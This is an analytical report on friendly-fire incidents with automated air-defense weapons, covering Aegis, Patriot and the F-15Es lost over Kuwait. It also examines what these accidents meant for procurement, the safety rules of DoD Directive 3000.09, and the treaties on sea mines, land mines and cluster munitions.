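The crew also had little practice with the aircraft they were protecting. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the carrier group. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the attack on the Houthis. Sailors disagreed about what they were shooting at, and calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored.

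### The captain, the software and the $55 million

Investigators held the captain responsible. They wrote that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", but also said people at several levels could have prevented it. Just over a month after the shootdown, a new captain replaced Justin Hodges in command of the ship. The Navy has not said whether this was a punishment. It removed the names from the investigation, and a senior officer told reporters he felt no "obligation to publish those results to the world".

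U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also concentrates on human causes: too little training with the group, poor cohesion and sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16.

Officers who briefed reporters the same day were more open about the equipment. One said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it across the fleet. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis, and had begun 15 new training initiatives. The software work was still going on.

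After the Gettysburg accident, the Navy blamed the captain but also admitted a fault in the weapon and paid to correct it. A finding of crew error therefore does not always prevent changes to the equipment. The fault may have been harder to dismiss because it affected other ships, which were still in combat. The Navy responded better than it had after the Vincennes shootdown, when it put off new displays for years.

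The shootdown probably does not explain all of the $55 million. By December 2025 more than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and TWZ quotes an officer as saying that the fighting had exposed several software problems in Aegis. The Navy would have had to deal with some of them even if the Gettysburg had never fired at a friendly jet, so $55 million is the most the accident could have added to the Aegis repair bill. The sum is also small for a weapon of this kind, since a single Aegis cruiser cost about $1.1 billion in the 1980s, twenty times as much.

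### The explosion over Sitra

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at Gulf states, which defended themselves largely with Patriot air-defense systems.

Before dawn on 9 March, an explosion damaged houses in the Mahazza neighbourhood on the island of Sitra, Bahrain, and injured 32 people, including children. U.S. Central Command said an Iranian drone had hit the neighbourhood and called reports of a failed Patriot missile a lie. Twelve days later, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved. Its spokesperson said the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in the air and saved lives (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*, Reuters, 2026).

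Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, three researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, had meanwhile studied videos and satellite images of the area. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* concludes with "moderate-to-high confidence" that the missile was American. The researchers traced its path back to a battery about seven kilometres away that had been there since at least 2009. Bahrain did not have Patriots of its own until 2024.

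A video shows the missile flying low, beside the much steeper smoke trail of another fired moments earlier. The researchers estimate that it was about 240 metres above sea level when it disappeared behind a building. A flash followed 1.3 seconds later, when the missile was probably over the damaged houses.

They considered four explanations:

1. The battery fired two missiles at one target, and the second malfunctioned and exploded over the houses.
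2. The second missile hit a real drone at low altitude, as Bahrain says.
3. The battery fired at a false radar return.
4. The missile missed a drone, which then exploded in the air over the same neighbourhood.

Lewis and colleagues think a malfunction is the most plausible explanation. The damage spread over several blocks without the crater a drone usually leaves, and fragments struck another house about 120 metres further along the missile's path. No drone debris has appeared in public. But the researchers had no missile fragments to examine either, and they could not rule out that the missile was aimed low on purpose. Three outside experts who saw the analysis found no reason to dispute it, according to *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026), a longer Reuters report carried by Dawn. Bahrain's spokesperson told Reuters that any suggestion of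 a malfunction was wrong.

What the Army should do next depends on the cause. If the missile broke, the Army should inspect others from the same batch. A false radar return would be a software problem much like the one in 2003. If Bahrain is right, Patriot worked, and the remedy is a rule about intercepting drones low over houses, a practice Lewis and colleagues call irresponsible. Neither government appears to have published a technical inquiry, and no repair, new rule or spending has been publicly linked to the explosion.

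### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A week before the explosion in Bahrain, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within minutes of each other. All six airmen ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks. That phrase could mean a missile battery or a fighter.

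On 5 March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The article treated the incident as a warning about letting machines make lethal decisions.

The evidence points more strongly to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 than to a Patriot. On 3 March, people familiar with the episode said that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six airmen suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. A video that emerged later shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown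 Gets Stranger By The Day*, Newdick (2026) considers the video genuine, though nobody has confirmed this, and describes the Patriot story as an early rumour.

It is still hard to see how a pilot could make this mistake three times at close range. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one missile might have gone off by accident, but not two, let alone three.

No official account has settled who or what shot down three U.S. F-15Es over Kuwait. The latest official list, in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, records them as "destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait" but gives no cause. In September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification. If a pilot fired, the Kuwait losses were not a failure of an automated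 weapon. Neither was the loss of an F-16 on 4 December 2026, which Central Command attributed to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The Kuwait losses should not count as evidence about Patriot unless the inquiry finds that a Patriot system was responsible.

New Lines Magazine reported that the United States had provided $800 million of support for Kuwait's Patriots so far that year. The article appeared three days after the shootdown, so nearly all of that support must have been arranged beforehand rather than in response to it.

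### Accident money and war money

The war added far more spending than can be traced to these accidents. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that by 29 June 2026 the Pentagon put the cost of the munitions used against Iran at $22.3 billion. That is about 400 times what the Navy spent on Aegis faults in the year after the Gettysburg accident. Washington also made three emergency declarations to speed up arms sales worth $25.32 billion in total to its partners in the region.

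Patriot missiles were among the weapons that ran down fastest. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported a CSIS estimate that American forces had used between 1,060 and 1,430 of the 2,330 in the stockpile, or 45 to 61 per cent. TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* reports that earlier support for Ukraine had already reduced supplies. The battery in Bahrain appears to have fired two missiles on the night of the explosion, which added almost nothing to the number the Army has to replace.

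The $22.3 billion covers every kind of munition, including Tomahawk cruise missiles, not just Patriot and Standard Missiles. It is also an estimate of what the forces used, and Congress may pay for more or fewer replacements. But that use explains why the Pentagon would be ordering interceptors in 2026 even if none of these accidents had happened.

War also makes the accidents more likely. Crews fire more often, keep equipment running longer and work beside units they hardly know. The battery at Dhahran ran for over 100 hours because Scuds might arrive at any time, and the Gettysburg had rejoined its group only three days before having to defend it. The same fighting uses up missiles, which the government then replaces. Orders would therefore tend to rise after accidents even if the accidents had no effect on buyers or made them slightly less willing to buy.

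Money spent on the particular fault is a fairer measure of an accident's effect. The Gettysburg shootdown clearly led to spending on IFF software and training. Dhahran led to an endurance test and perhaps to some of the support for later upgrades, but the software correction that followed was already on its way. No comparable spending is known for Bahrain.

Accidents also add the cost of replacing what they destroy. New Lines Magazine put the cost of the three F-15Es at nearly a quarter of a billion dollars, several times what the Navy spent on Aegis repairs. The Congressional Research Service lists these jets alongside aircraft that Iran destroyed, and suggests that Congress consider replacement costs, factory capacity and changes in the enemy threat. It does not suggest asking how allied forces misidentified three friendly fighters. Listing the jets as war losses makes buying new ones the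 easiest response.

For some years, deliveries will show little about confidence in these weapons. *The American Military’s Center of Gravity*, from POGO, a group that monitors government spending, gives lead times of four to seven years for replacing munitions used in the war. It also cites CSIS's view that factories cannot deliver advanced interceptors much faster, however much Congress spends. A missile ordered in the autumn of 2026 might therefore arrive between 2030 and 2033. If Patriot deliveries stay low until then, the most likely reason is limited factory capacity, and a rise would mostly reflect orders to refill the stockpile.

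## Safety rules for buying later weapons

A government can keep buying a weapon that caused an accident and still make later weapons pass stricter checks. The clearest American example is the 1967 fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. An unguided rocket started the fire, not an automated weapon, but the fire led to lasting rules for new munitions. Those rules are a useful comparison for the rules on autonomy that the Pentagon issued 45 years later.

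### The Forrestal fire

On 29 July 1967 the carrier Forrestal was preparing to launch aircraft against North Vietnam. An electrical fault fired a Zuni rocket from a parked fighter, and the rocket tore open another jet's fuel tank. About 90 seconds later, a bomb lying in the burning fuel exploded among the men fighting the fire. Naval Safety Command counts 134 killed, 161 injured and 21 aircraft destroyed.

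Sailors on the Forrestal had removed a safeguard by connecting the rocket's firing circuit before the fighter reached the catapult. Naval Safety Command still uses the fire to teach sailors about the dangers of "procedural non-compliance", but the Navy responded to it by changing its requirements for equipment as well as people. After the Vincennes shootdown, a similar emphasis on human error made changes to the equipment optional.

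The Navy kept both the Forrestal and the Zuni rocket in service. The ship served until September 1993, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*. In January 1969, exhaust from a machine used to start jet engines heated another Zuni on USS Enterprise until it exploded, causing a fire that killed 28 people.

### The safety board and munitions that resist fire

After the Forrestal fire, the Navy set up the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board to examine weapons before they went to sea. Slides from a fuze conference held by NDIA, a defence industry association, list munitions tests that include burning them in a fuel fire, heating them slowly, shooting them with a bullet, and checking whether radio signals can set them off. In the late 1980s the board added technical panels, one of which now examines software. The Army and Air Force have their own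 safety boards, according to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005).

It is less clear whether the Navy's board can stop a weapon. One of its members, the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center, says its own role is to make recommendations to the officials who run the programme. The board works under the Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882. Engineers rate each hazard by its likelihood and potential harm, and the worse the rating, the more senior the official who must accept the risk. The board can therefore make a dangerous weapon harder to approve, but a sufficiently senior official can apparently approve it anyway. There is no known public example of the board ending a programme. Its main effect may be to make engineers correct designs before a review, which would leave little trace in a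 budget.

Making the munitions safer took longer. *The USS FORRESTAL (CVA-59) fire and munition explosions*, a history of this work, explains that early improvements gave crews more time before a heated bomb exploded but did not make the explosion less violent. In 1984 the Navy adopted a policy of buying "insensitive munitions", which are meant to burn rather than explode when heated or struck. Congress made the Secretary of Defense responsible for their safety in 2001, but only "to the extent practicable", so a munition that fails a test can still enter service.

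Even with that exception, the rule has a great advantage. Anyone can put a bomb in a fire and see what happens.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The nearest equivalent for automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. Its stated aim was to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The department defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003 fits that definition because the Patriot crew, although they fired deliberately, meant to hit a missile.

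An autonomous weapon needs two approvals in addition to the ordinary purchasing process. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before full engineering development begins. Before the forces can use the weapon, it must pass a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

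The first review mostly covers design and plans. Officials check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or request an operator's input. The second review calls for trained operators, evidence from realistic tests, and a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves. The 1991 accident at Dhahran shows why speed matters, since the corrected Patriot software arrived a day after the Scud hit.

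Other requirements apply even to semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need the senior review. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and show the state of the system. After the first operational tests, any software change needs further testing to confirm that the change has not weakened a safety feature. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. That requirement would have been useful for Patriot, which the Army used in both wars with Iraq in conditions its designers had not expected.

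### The weapons that escape senior review

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, if an operator supervises them and the intended targets are equipment rather than people.
- Similar supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
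- Non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physically striking it.

The exemption for defending bases and crewed ships covers the usual work of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx. It depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so a battery meant to shoot down missiles would qualify even if it sometimes mistook an aircraft for one. The directive's strictest part therefore does not apply to the kind of weapon that caused most of the American accidents described so far.

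The case for the exemption is reasonable, but it does not explain why senior officials should not examine a new weapon that has an automatic mode. The case is that these weapons were in service long before 2012, and that operators need an automatic mode because some targets arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

The boundary of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is also uncertain. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In Just Security, Tan imagines a drone swarm sent after a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking a group that a person chose, and the swarm could be exempt from the senior review only if they are.

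The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Such a waiver is most likely in wartime, when crews are also most likely to use a weapon in conditions its designers did not expect.

### Whether the accidents shaped the directive

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023) annotates the reissued directive. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that published Hawley's *Patriot Wars* in 2017. That connection shows that people close to the policy took the Patriot shootdowns seriously, but *Patriot Wars* came out after the original directive, so the connection cannot show what caused the directive.

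The directive's wording is better evidence. The 2012 version already listed many causes of failure, from human error to coding mistakes, several of which had appeared in the Patriot or Aegis accidents. The 2023 version adds that displays should make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers in April 2003 was unclear about that distinction.

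Still, the directive mentions no accident, and a careful engineer could have written much the same list from general experience. The Pentagon had another reason to write a policy, because drones and software were making new kinds of autonomous weapon practical. The accidents probably informed the directive, but no public statement by its drafters shows that they prompted it. The link is much weaker than the one between the Forrestal fire and the Navy's safety board.

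The January 2023 reissue changed little. It was 24 pages long, up from 15, and added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on development. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change".

### What the reviews have stopped

Nobody outside the government can say how strict the senior review is. Congressional researchers wrote in 2019 that they knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had, saying he could not comment on individual weapons. As of July 2026, Tan knew of no report that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

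There is no publicly known case of a weapon being refused or altered under the directive. Officials may have refused weapons in secret. Programme managers may have kept a person in the decision to fire to avoid the review, in which case the directive has changed designs without any refusal. Or the services may not have had a weapon ready that required the review. The public record does not show which of these happened. Some legislators may know more, because a law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to report annually to the defence committees of Congress on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons.

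In October 2026, GAO reported that Pentagon projects using AI, including weapons projects, did not always follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included one for recognising targets.

### Hawley's objection

Hawley's complaint that nobody had clearly defined "positive human control" also applies to the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Tan, this standard has no agreed definition, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

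The diplomats had good reason to want a flexible rule. Requiring a person to approve every shot might make Patriot useless against a large missile attack. A rule that a person only be able to stop the weapon would have allowed the arrangement under which a Patriot killed Lieutenant White, hitting his Hornet before anyone intervened. But even a flexible rule needs some way to tell when a weapon fails to meet it. The Navy can see whether a bomb explodes in a fire, but no comparable result shows that a crew has exercised too little judgment.

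Testers could get closer to a measurable standard by mixing false missile tracks with real ones and counting how often a crew wrongly fires. But the Army's 2006 test of Patriot software produced simulated fratricides, and the Army still asked to release the software. A measurable standard would therefore not have been enough without someone able to refuse the release.

The claim that safety rules are the main lasting effect of accidents is convincing for naval munitions but doubtful for automated weapons. The directive is only indirectly linked to the accidents, its central standard is vague, and its senior review does not cover most of the weapons involved. The Army's decision to stop using Patriot's automatic mode is a narrower response, but official sources attribute it to the accidents, and anyone can tell whether a crew has obeyed it.

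### The 2026 revision and the testing office

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for reliable systems and rigorous testing. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

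A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weakening the safeguards "risks friendly fire and civilian harm incidents". Gallego added that an enemy might provoke such an accident so that an ally would expel American forces. This argument applies to purchasing as well as safety, because a weapon is worth less if the United States could lose a base by using it.

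Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, was less worried and told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Patriot's history gives some reason to doubt that. A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the Hornet in 2003. The directive does not require a person in the loop, and its senior review decides which weapons may fire without one.

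Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to buy these weapons faster. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November Hegseth also moved to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons defend bases and could qualify for the exemption from senior review, so the ordinary approvals matter more for them.

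Much of the remaining protection depends on DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, which sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether major weapons meet them. Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025. The Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testers were already under pressure to move faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon considered modernising its tests crucial to delivering weapons sooner, but had not updated its policies to support that modernisation.

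The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law in June that would instead tighten the safety rules. It would put the directive's review into statute and require autonomous weapons to have a means of human intervention and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, the incidents that are now hardest to find. The committee gave DOT&E the job of making sure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

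## Treaties on mines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons

A sea mine that explodes when a ship touches it is a very simple automated weapon. It cannot tell a warship from a fishing boat, and nobody decides when it fires once it is in the water. Governments have argued about such weapons since long before computers. With land mines and cluster munitions, many governments went further than national rules on autonomy do and gave up whole classes of weapon.

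### Drifting mines and the Hague Convention of 1907

Russia and Japan laid between 3,000 and 5,000 contact mines around Port Arthur, on the coast of northern China, before and after the port surrendered in their war of 1904–05. According to a U.S. Navy memorandum enclosed with the Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906), the chains that held the mines to the seabed rusted or wore through as the sea moved them, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather. The weight of a chain that broke near the bottom kept the mine just under the surface, out of sight.

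Sailors reported 100 to 150 loose mines to the ports, and the Navy thought these were a small percentage of the total. In September 1905 an American squadron passed the Shantung promontory safely. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists 19 ships from at least six countries that drifting mines had destroyed off China by 1906. China told the peace conference at The Hague that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907).

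The American government favoured a treaty but not a ban. The Navy called sea mines a cheap and valuable defence for a country with a long coast, and did not want to lose them. Its acting secretary, Truman Newberry, argued that a country at war had no right to protect itself by endangering neutral ships, and that its remedy was "to improve" its contact mines. He admitted that one of the Navy's own mines would be dangerous if it broke loose, but thought it would not be hard to alter.

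Other governments divided according to their naval power. The dominant naval powers wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, while rising powers wanted to keep them as a cheap way to block harbours and slow a pursuer, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014). The Spectator (1907) noted that Russia and Japan, whose mines had caused the trouble, both wanted to prohibit floating mines entirely. Germany would promise only to limit its use of mines to cases of "imperative necessity".

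The result was a compromise, the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). It requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and unanchored ones to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Newberry had wanted to ban unanchored mines outright because he expected governments to argue over any "limited time", and the one-hour limit at least avoided that dispute.

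The convention called for mines to be redesigned. Countries with older mines promised to convert them "as soon as possible", but it set no deadline and provided for no inspections. It also forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a government could get round the ban by claiming a second purpose.

The 1907 mine convention's worst weakness was Article 7, under which the rules applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined. Only 27 countries ratified the convention, Russia was not among them, and it has never strictly applied in any war since. Levie (1972) argues in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of the two world wars amply showed how inadequate the 1907 controls were.

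The convention is also out of date. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) points out that, read strictly, it covers only contact mines, not the later kinds that react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. It is still the only treaty specifically about sea mines. Lawyers now treat its main principles as binding on everyone through custom, including the requirement that whoever lays a mine must keep some control of it or be able to make it safe.

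Contact mines are still in use too. One badly damaged the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in the Persian Gulf in April 1988, less than three months before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 in the same region. In March 2022 Turkish and Romanian divers destroyed contact mines drifting in the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. The mines had evidently come loose without becoming harmless, which the 1907 convention had tried to prevent.

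### The land mine ban

Anti-personnel land mines have the same defect as the mines off Port Arthur, because they keep working after the war ends. A mine that kills a farmer ten years after a ceasefire is working as designed, but it has killed someone its users had no reason to kill. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends on whether its users needed it to stop working, and most armies in the 1990s found long-lived mines cheap and convenient.

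By the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. Governments first tried to make the weapon safer by changing its design. In 1996 they amended a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The amendment required at least 90 per cent of mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup had to switch off most of the rest, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still worked after 120 days.

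Scattered mines that met those figures would have been much safer, but the figures did not apply to ordinary mines laid by hand in marked and guarded fields. The CCW also works by consensus, so the countries that most wanted to keep mines could block anything stronger. Canada therefore invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside it, and in December 1997 they signed the Ottawa treaty. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles. Each member has four years to destroy its stock and ten years to clear its minefields, though it can ask for more time to clear them.

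The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty greatly reduced purchases of anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined and have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join, although the United States bought no new anti-personnel mines for decades after 1997.

Two differences help explain why no shootdown has led to cancellation on this scale. Mines had killed civilians for decades in dozens of countries, so no inquiry could attribute the deaths to one crew's mistake. Many armies also thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas a navy that gave up Aegis would have lost its carriers' main air defence.

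### The M85 and the argument over dud rates

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground until somebody disturbs them. The United States dropped about 270 million submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and as many as 30 per cent may have failed. The deaths these have caused since the war come from a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

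A better fuze is the obvious way to leave fewer duds, and by the early 2000s the standard example was the Israeli-designed M85 submunition. If its main fuze failed on impact, a second mechanism was meant to detonate it seconds later. Tests in several countries had found a dud rate of roughly 1 or 2 per cent. Britain bought the M85 and fired it in Iraq in 2003.

Israel fired M85 submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, along with a far larger number of older submunitions that had no self-destruct mechanism. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern studied the strike sites for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. In a 2007 report on the M85's reliability, they concluded that about 10 per cent of the self-destructing M85s had failed.

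One British shell carried 49 M85s. A hundred such shells would scatter 4,900 submunitions, and the number left unexploded would be

4,900 × 0.01 = 49 at the tested rate, and 4,900 × 0.10 = 490 at the rate in Lebanon.

Testers had usually fired well-kept ammunition at hard, flat ground, whereas in Lebanon the submunitions fell on soft soil, orchards and buildings. The backup self-destruct mechanism also depended on the submunition arming itself on the way down, so a submunition that failed to arm could not self-destruct either. When two safeguards can fail from the same cause, they give much less protection than their separate failure rates suggest.

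The 10 per cent failure rate is an estimate made on the ground after the war, without an exact count of the submunitions that artillery had fired or that residents had already moved. It could be several percentage points too high and still exceed the rate found in tests. Even a true rate of 1 per cent would not have made cluster munitions safe in the numbers that armies use. Israel fired up to 4 million submunitions of all types into Lebanon, so a 1 per cent failure rate would have left up to 40,000 unexploded.

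The study came out while governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, again outside the CCW. Several of them, including Britain, wanted an exemption for submunitions that passed a reliability test or had a self-destruct mechanism. After the war in Lebanon, that position was hard to defend. Britain had withdrawn its older cluster munitions in March 2007 but kept the M85, which it considered acceptable. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up the M85 as well.

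Britain's decision is one of the clearest cases in which a malfunction helped end a weapon's service. The British army had bought a supposedly safe model, evidence from a war showed that it was not safe enough, and the government withdrew it and destroyed the stock. But allies and campaigners were also pressing Britain to sign a treaty, and the dud rate alone would probably not have been enough to bring about the withdrawal.

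### An exemption for weapons that find their own targets

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) does not mention a permitted dud rate. Its negotiators exempted weapons by design instead. A munition escapes the ban only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which

- weighs more than four kilograms,
- can detect and engage a single target,
- has an electronic self-destruct mechanism, and
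- has an electronic means of switching itself off.

The second condition favours automation. A submunition that looks for a tank and fires only if it finds one is less indiscriminate than one that explodes wherever it lands. The German SMArt 155 shell, which releases two submunitions that search for vehicles, is therefore legal under the treaty. The ability to choose a target helps to make a weapon acceptable under this treaty, although the same ability worries campaigners against autonomous weapons.

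### The CBU-105

The American CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon works on the same principle but on a larger scale. An aircraft drops the bomb, which opens and releases ten canisters on parachutes. Near the ground, a small rocket spins each canister, which throws out four discs, called skeets, that scan the ground with an infrared sensor and a laser. If a skeet detects something with the heat and shape of a vehicle, the skeet fires a metal slug at the target. A skeet that finds nothing is supposed to blow itself up in the air, and if that fails, its battery runs down.

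The pilot chooses the area, and the weapon's 40 skeets find vehicles there without a person approving the individual targets. Because it has so many skeets, and each weighs less than four kilograms, the weapon falls well outside the exemption in the cluster convention, but the United States never joined the convention.

From 2009, U.S. law allowed exports of cluster munitions only if no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions failed and the buyer agreed not to use them where civilians were known to be present. The CBU-105 was the only cluster munition the government considered good enough to export. Its maker, Textron, sold it to several countries, including India, and in August 2013 won a $641 million contract to make 1,300 for Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Air Force had not bought any since about 2007, so the weapon's future depended on foreign orders.

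A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in March 2015. Human Rights Watch soon reported that the coalition was using CBU-105s, some near villages, and that they had injured civilians. At some sites its researchers documented skeets that had not exploded, and canisters that had reached the ground with all four skeets still attached.

These finds prove that the weapon sometimes failed, but they do not establish how often. If each skeet had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that a bomb would leave at least one dud would be

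1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> = 0.33.

A weapon that met the American standard would still leave a dud after about one strike in three. The canisters that never released their skeets are stronger evidence against the weapon, because in each one a single cause made all four skeets fail. Each bomb carries ten canisters, so if 1 per cent of canisters failed this way, about one bomb in ten would have at least one failed canister. Outsiders cannot calculate the real failure rate because they do not know how many bombs the coalition dropped, but the M85's history is a reason to expect a higher rate than in tests.

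In May 2016 the Obama administration put a hold on transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. American officials spoke of reports that the Saudi-led coalition had used them where civilians were present, rather than of dud rates. The hold may have stopped few weapons, because Textron was due to complete the 2013 order by the end of 2015. In June the House of Representatives rejected a measure to ban such transfers by 216 votes to 204.

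Textron announced on 30 August 2016 that it would stop making the weapon. It told investors that sales depended on foreign customers, who needed approval from the administration and Congress, and that "the current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals". It also cited falling orders. Textron did not say the weapon was defective, and had long defended it as a safer alternative to older cluster munitions.

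Production of the CBU-105 ended after reported malfunctions, but the link is indirect. The failures in Yemen helped critics argue that the weapon violated the conditions for its export, which made approvals harder to get. Civilian injuries and anger over the Saudi campaign mattered at least as much. The CBU-105 was also in a weak commercial position because it had no large domestic customer that kept ordering it, as Patriot did after 2003.

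In 2017 the Pentagon dropped its plan to stop using less reliable cluster munitions after 2018. In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine older cluster shells, whose submunitions had no self-destruct mechanism, because ordinary artillery shells were running short. These were much cruder than the most selective US cluster munition, which the United States had let go out of production seven years earlier.

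### Leaving the treaties

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions convention, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw. Its government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out an effective weapon.

The mine treaty lost more members. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They wrote that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland followed two weeks later. All five border Russia, counting its exclave of Kaliningrad. Russia had never joined the treaty and had laid mines across much of occupied Ukraine.

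A withdrawal takes effect six months after a government gives notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not allow a country at war to leave until the war ends.

The governments that left the treaty had come to see Russia as a greater danger, which raised the value of a cheap weapon that can slow an invading army. They did not base their case on mines having become safer. Finland joined the treaty in 2012, finished destroying about a million mines in 2015, and within ten years was planning to acquire them again. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so sharing a border with Russia was not enough by itself to make a country leave.

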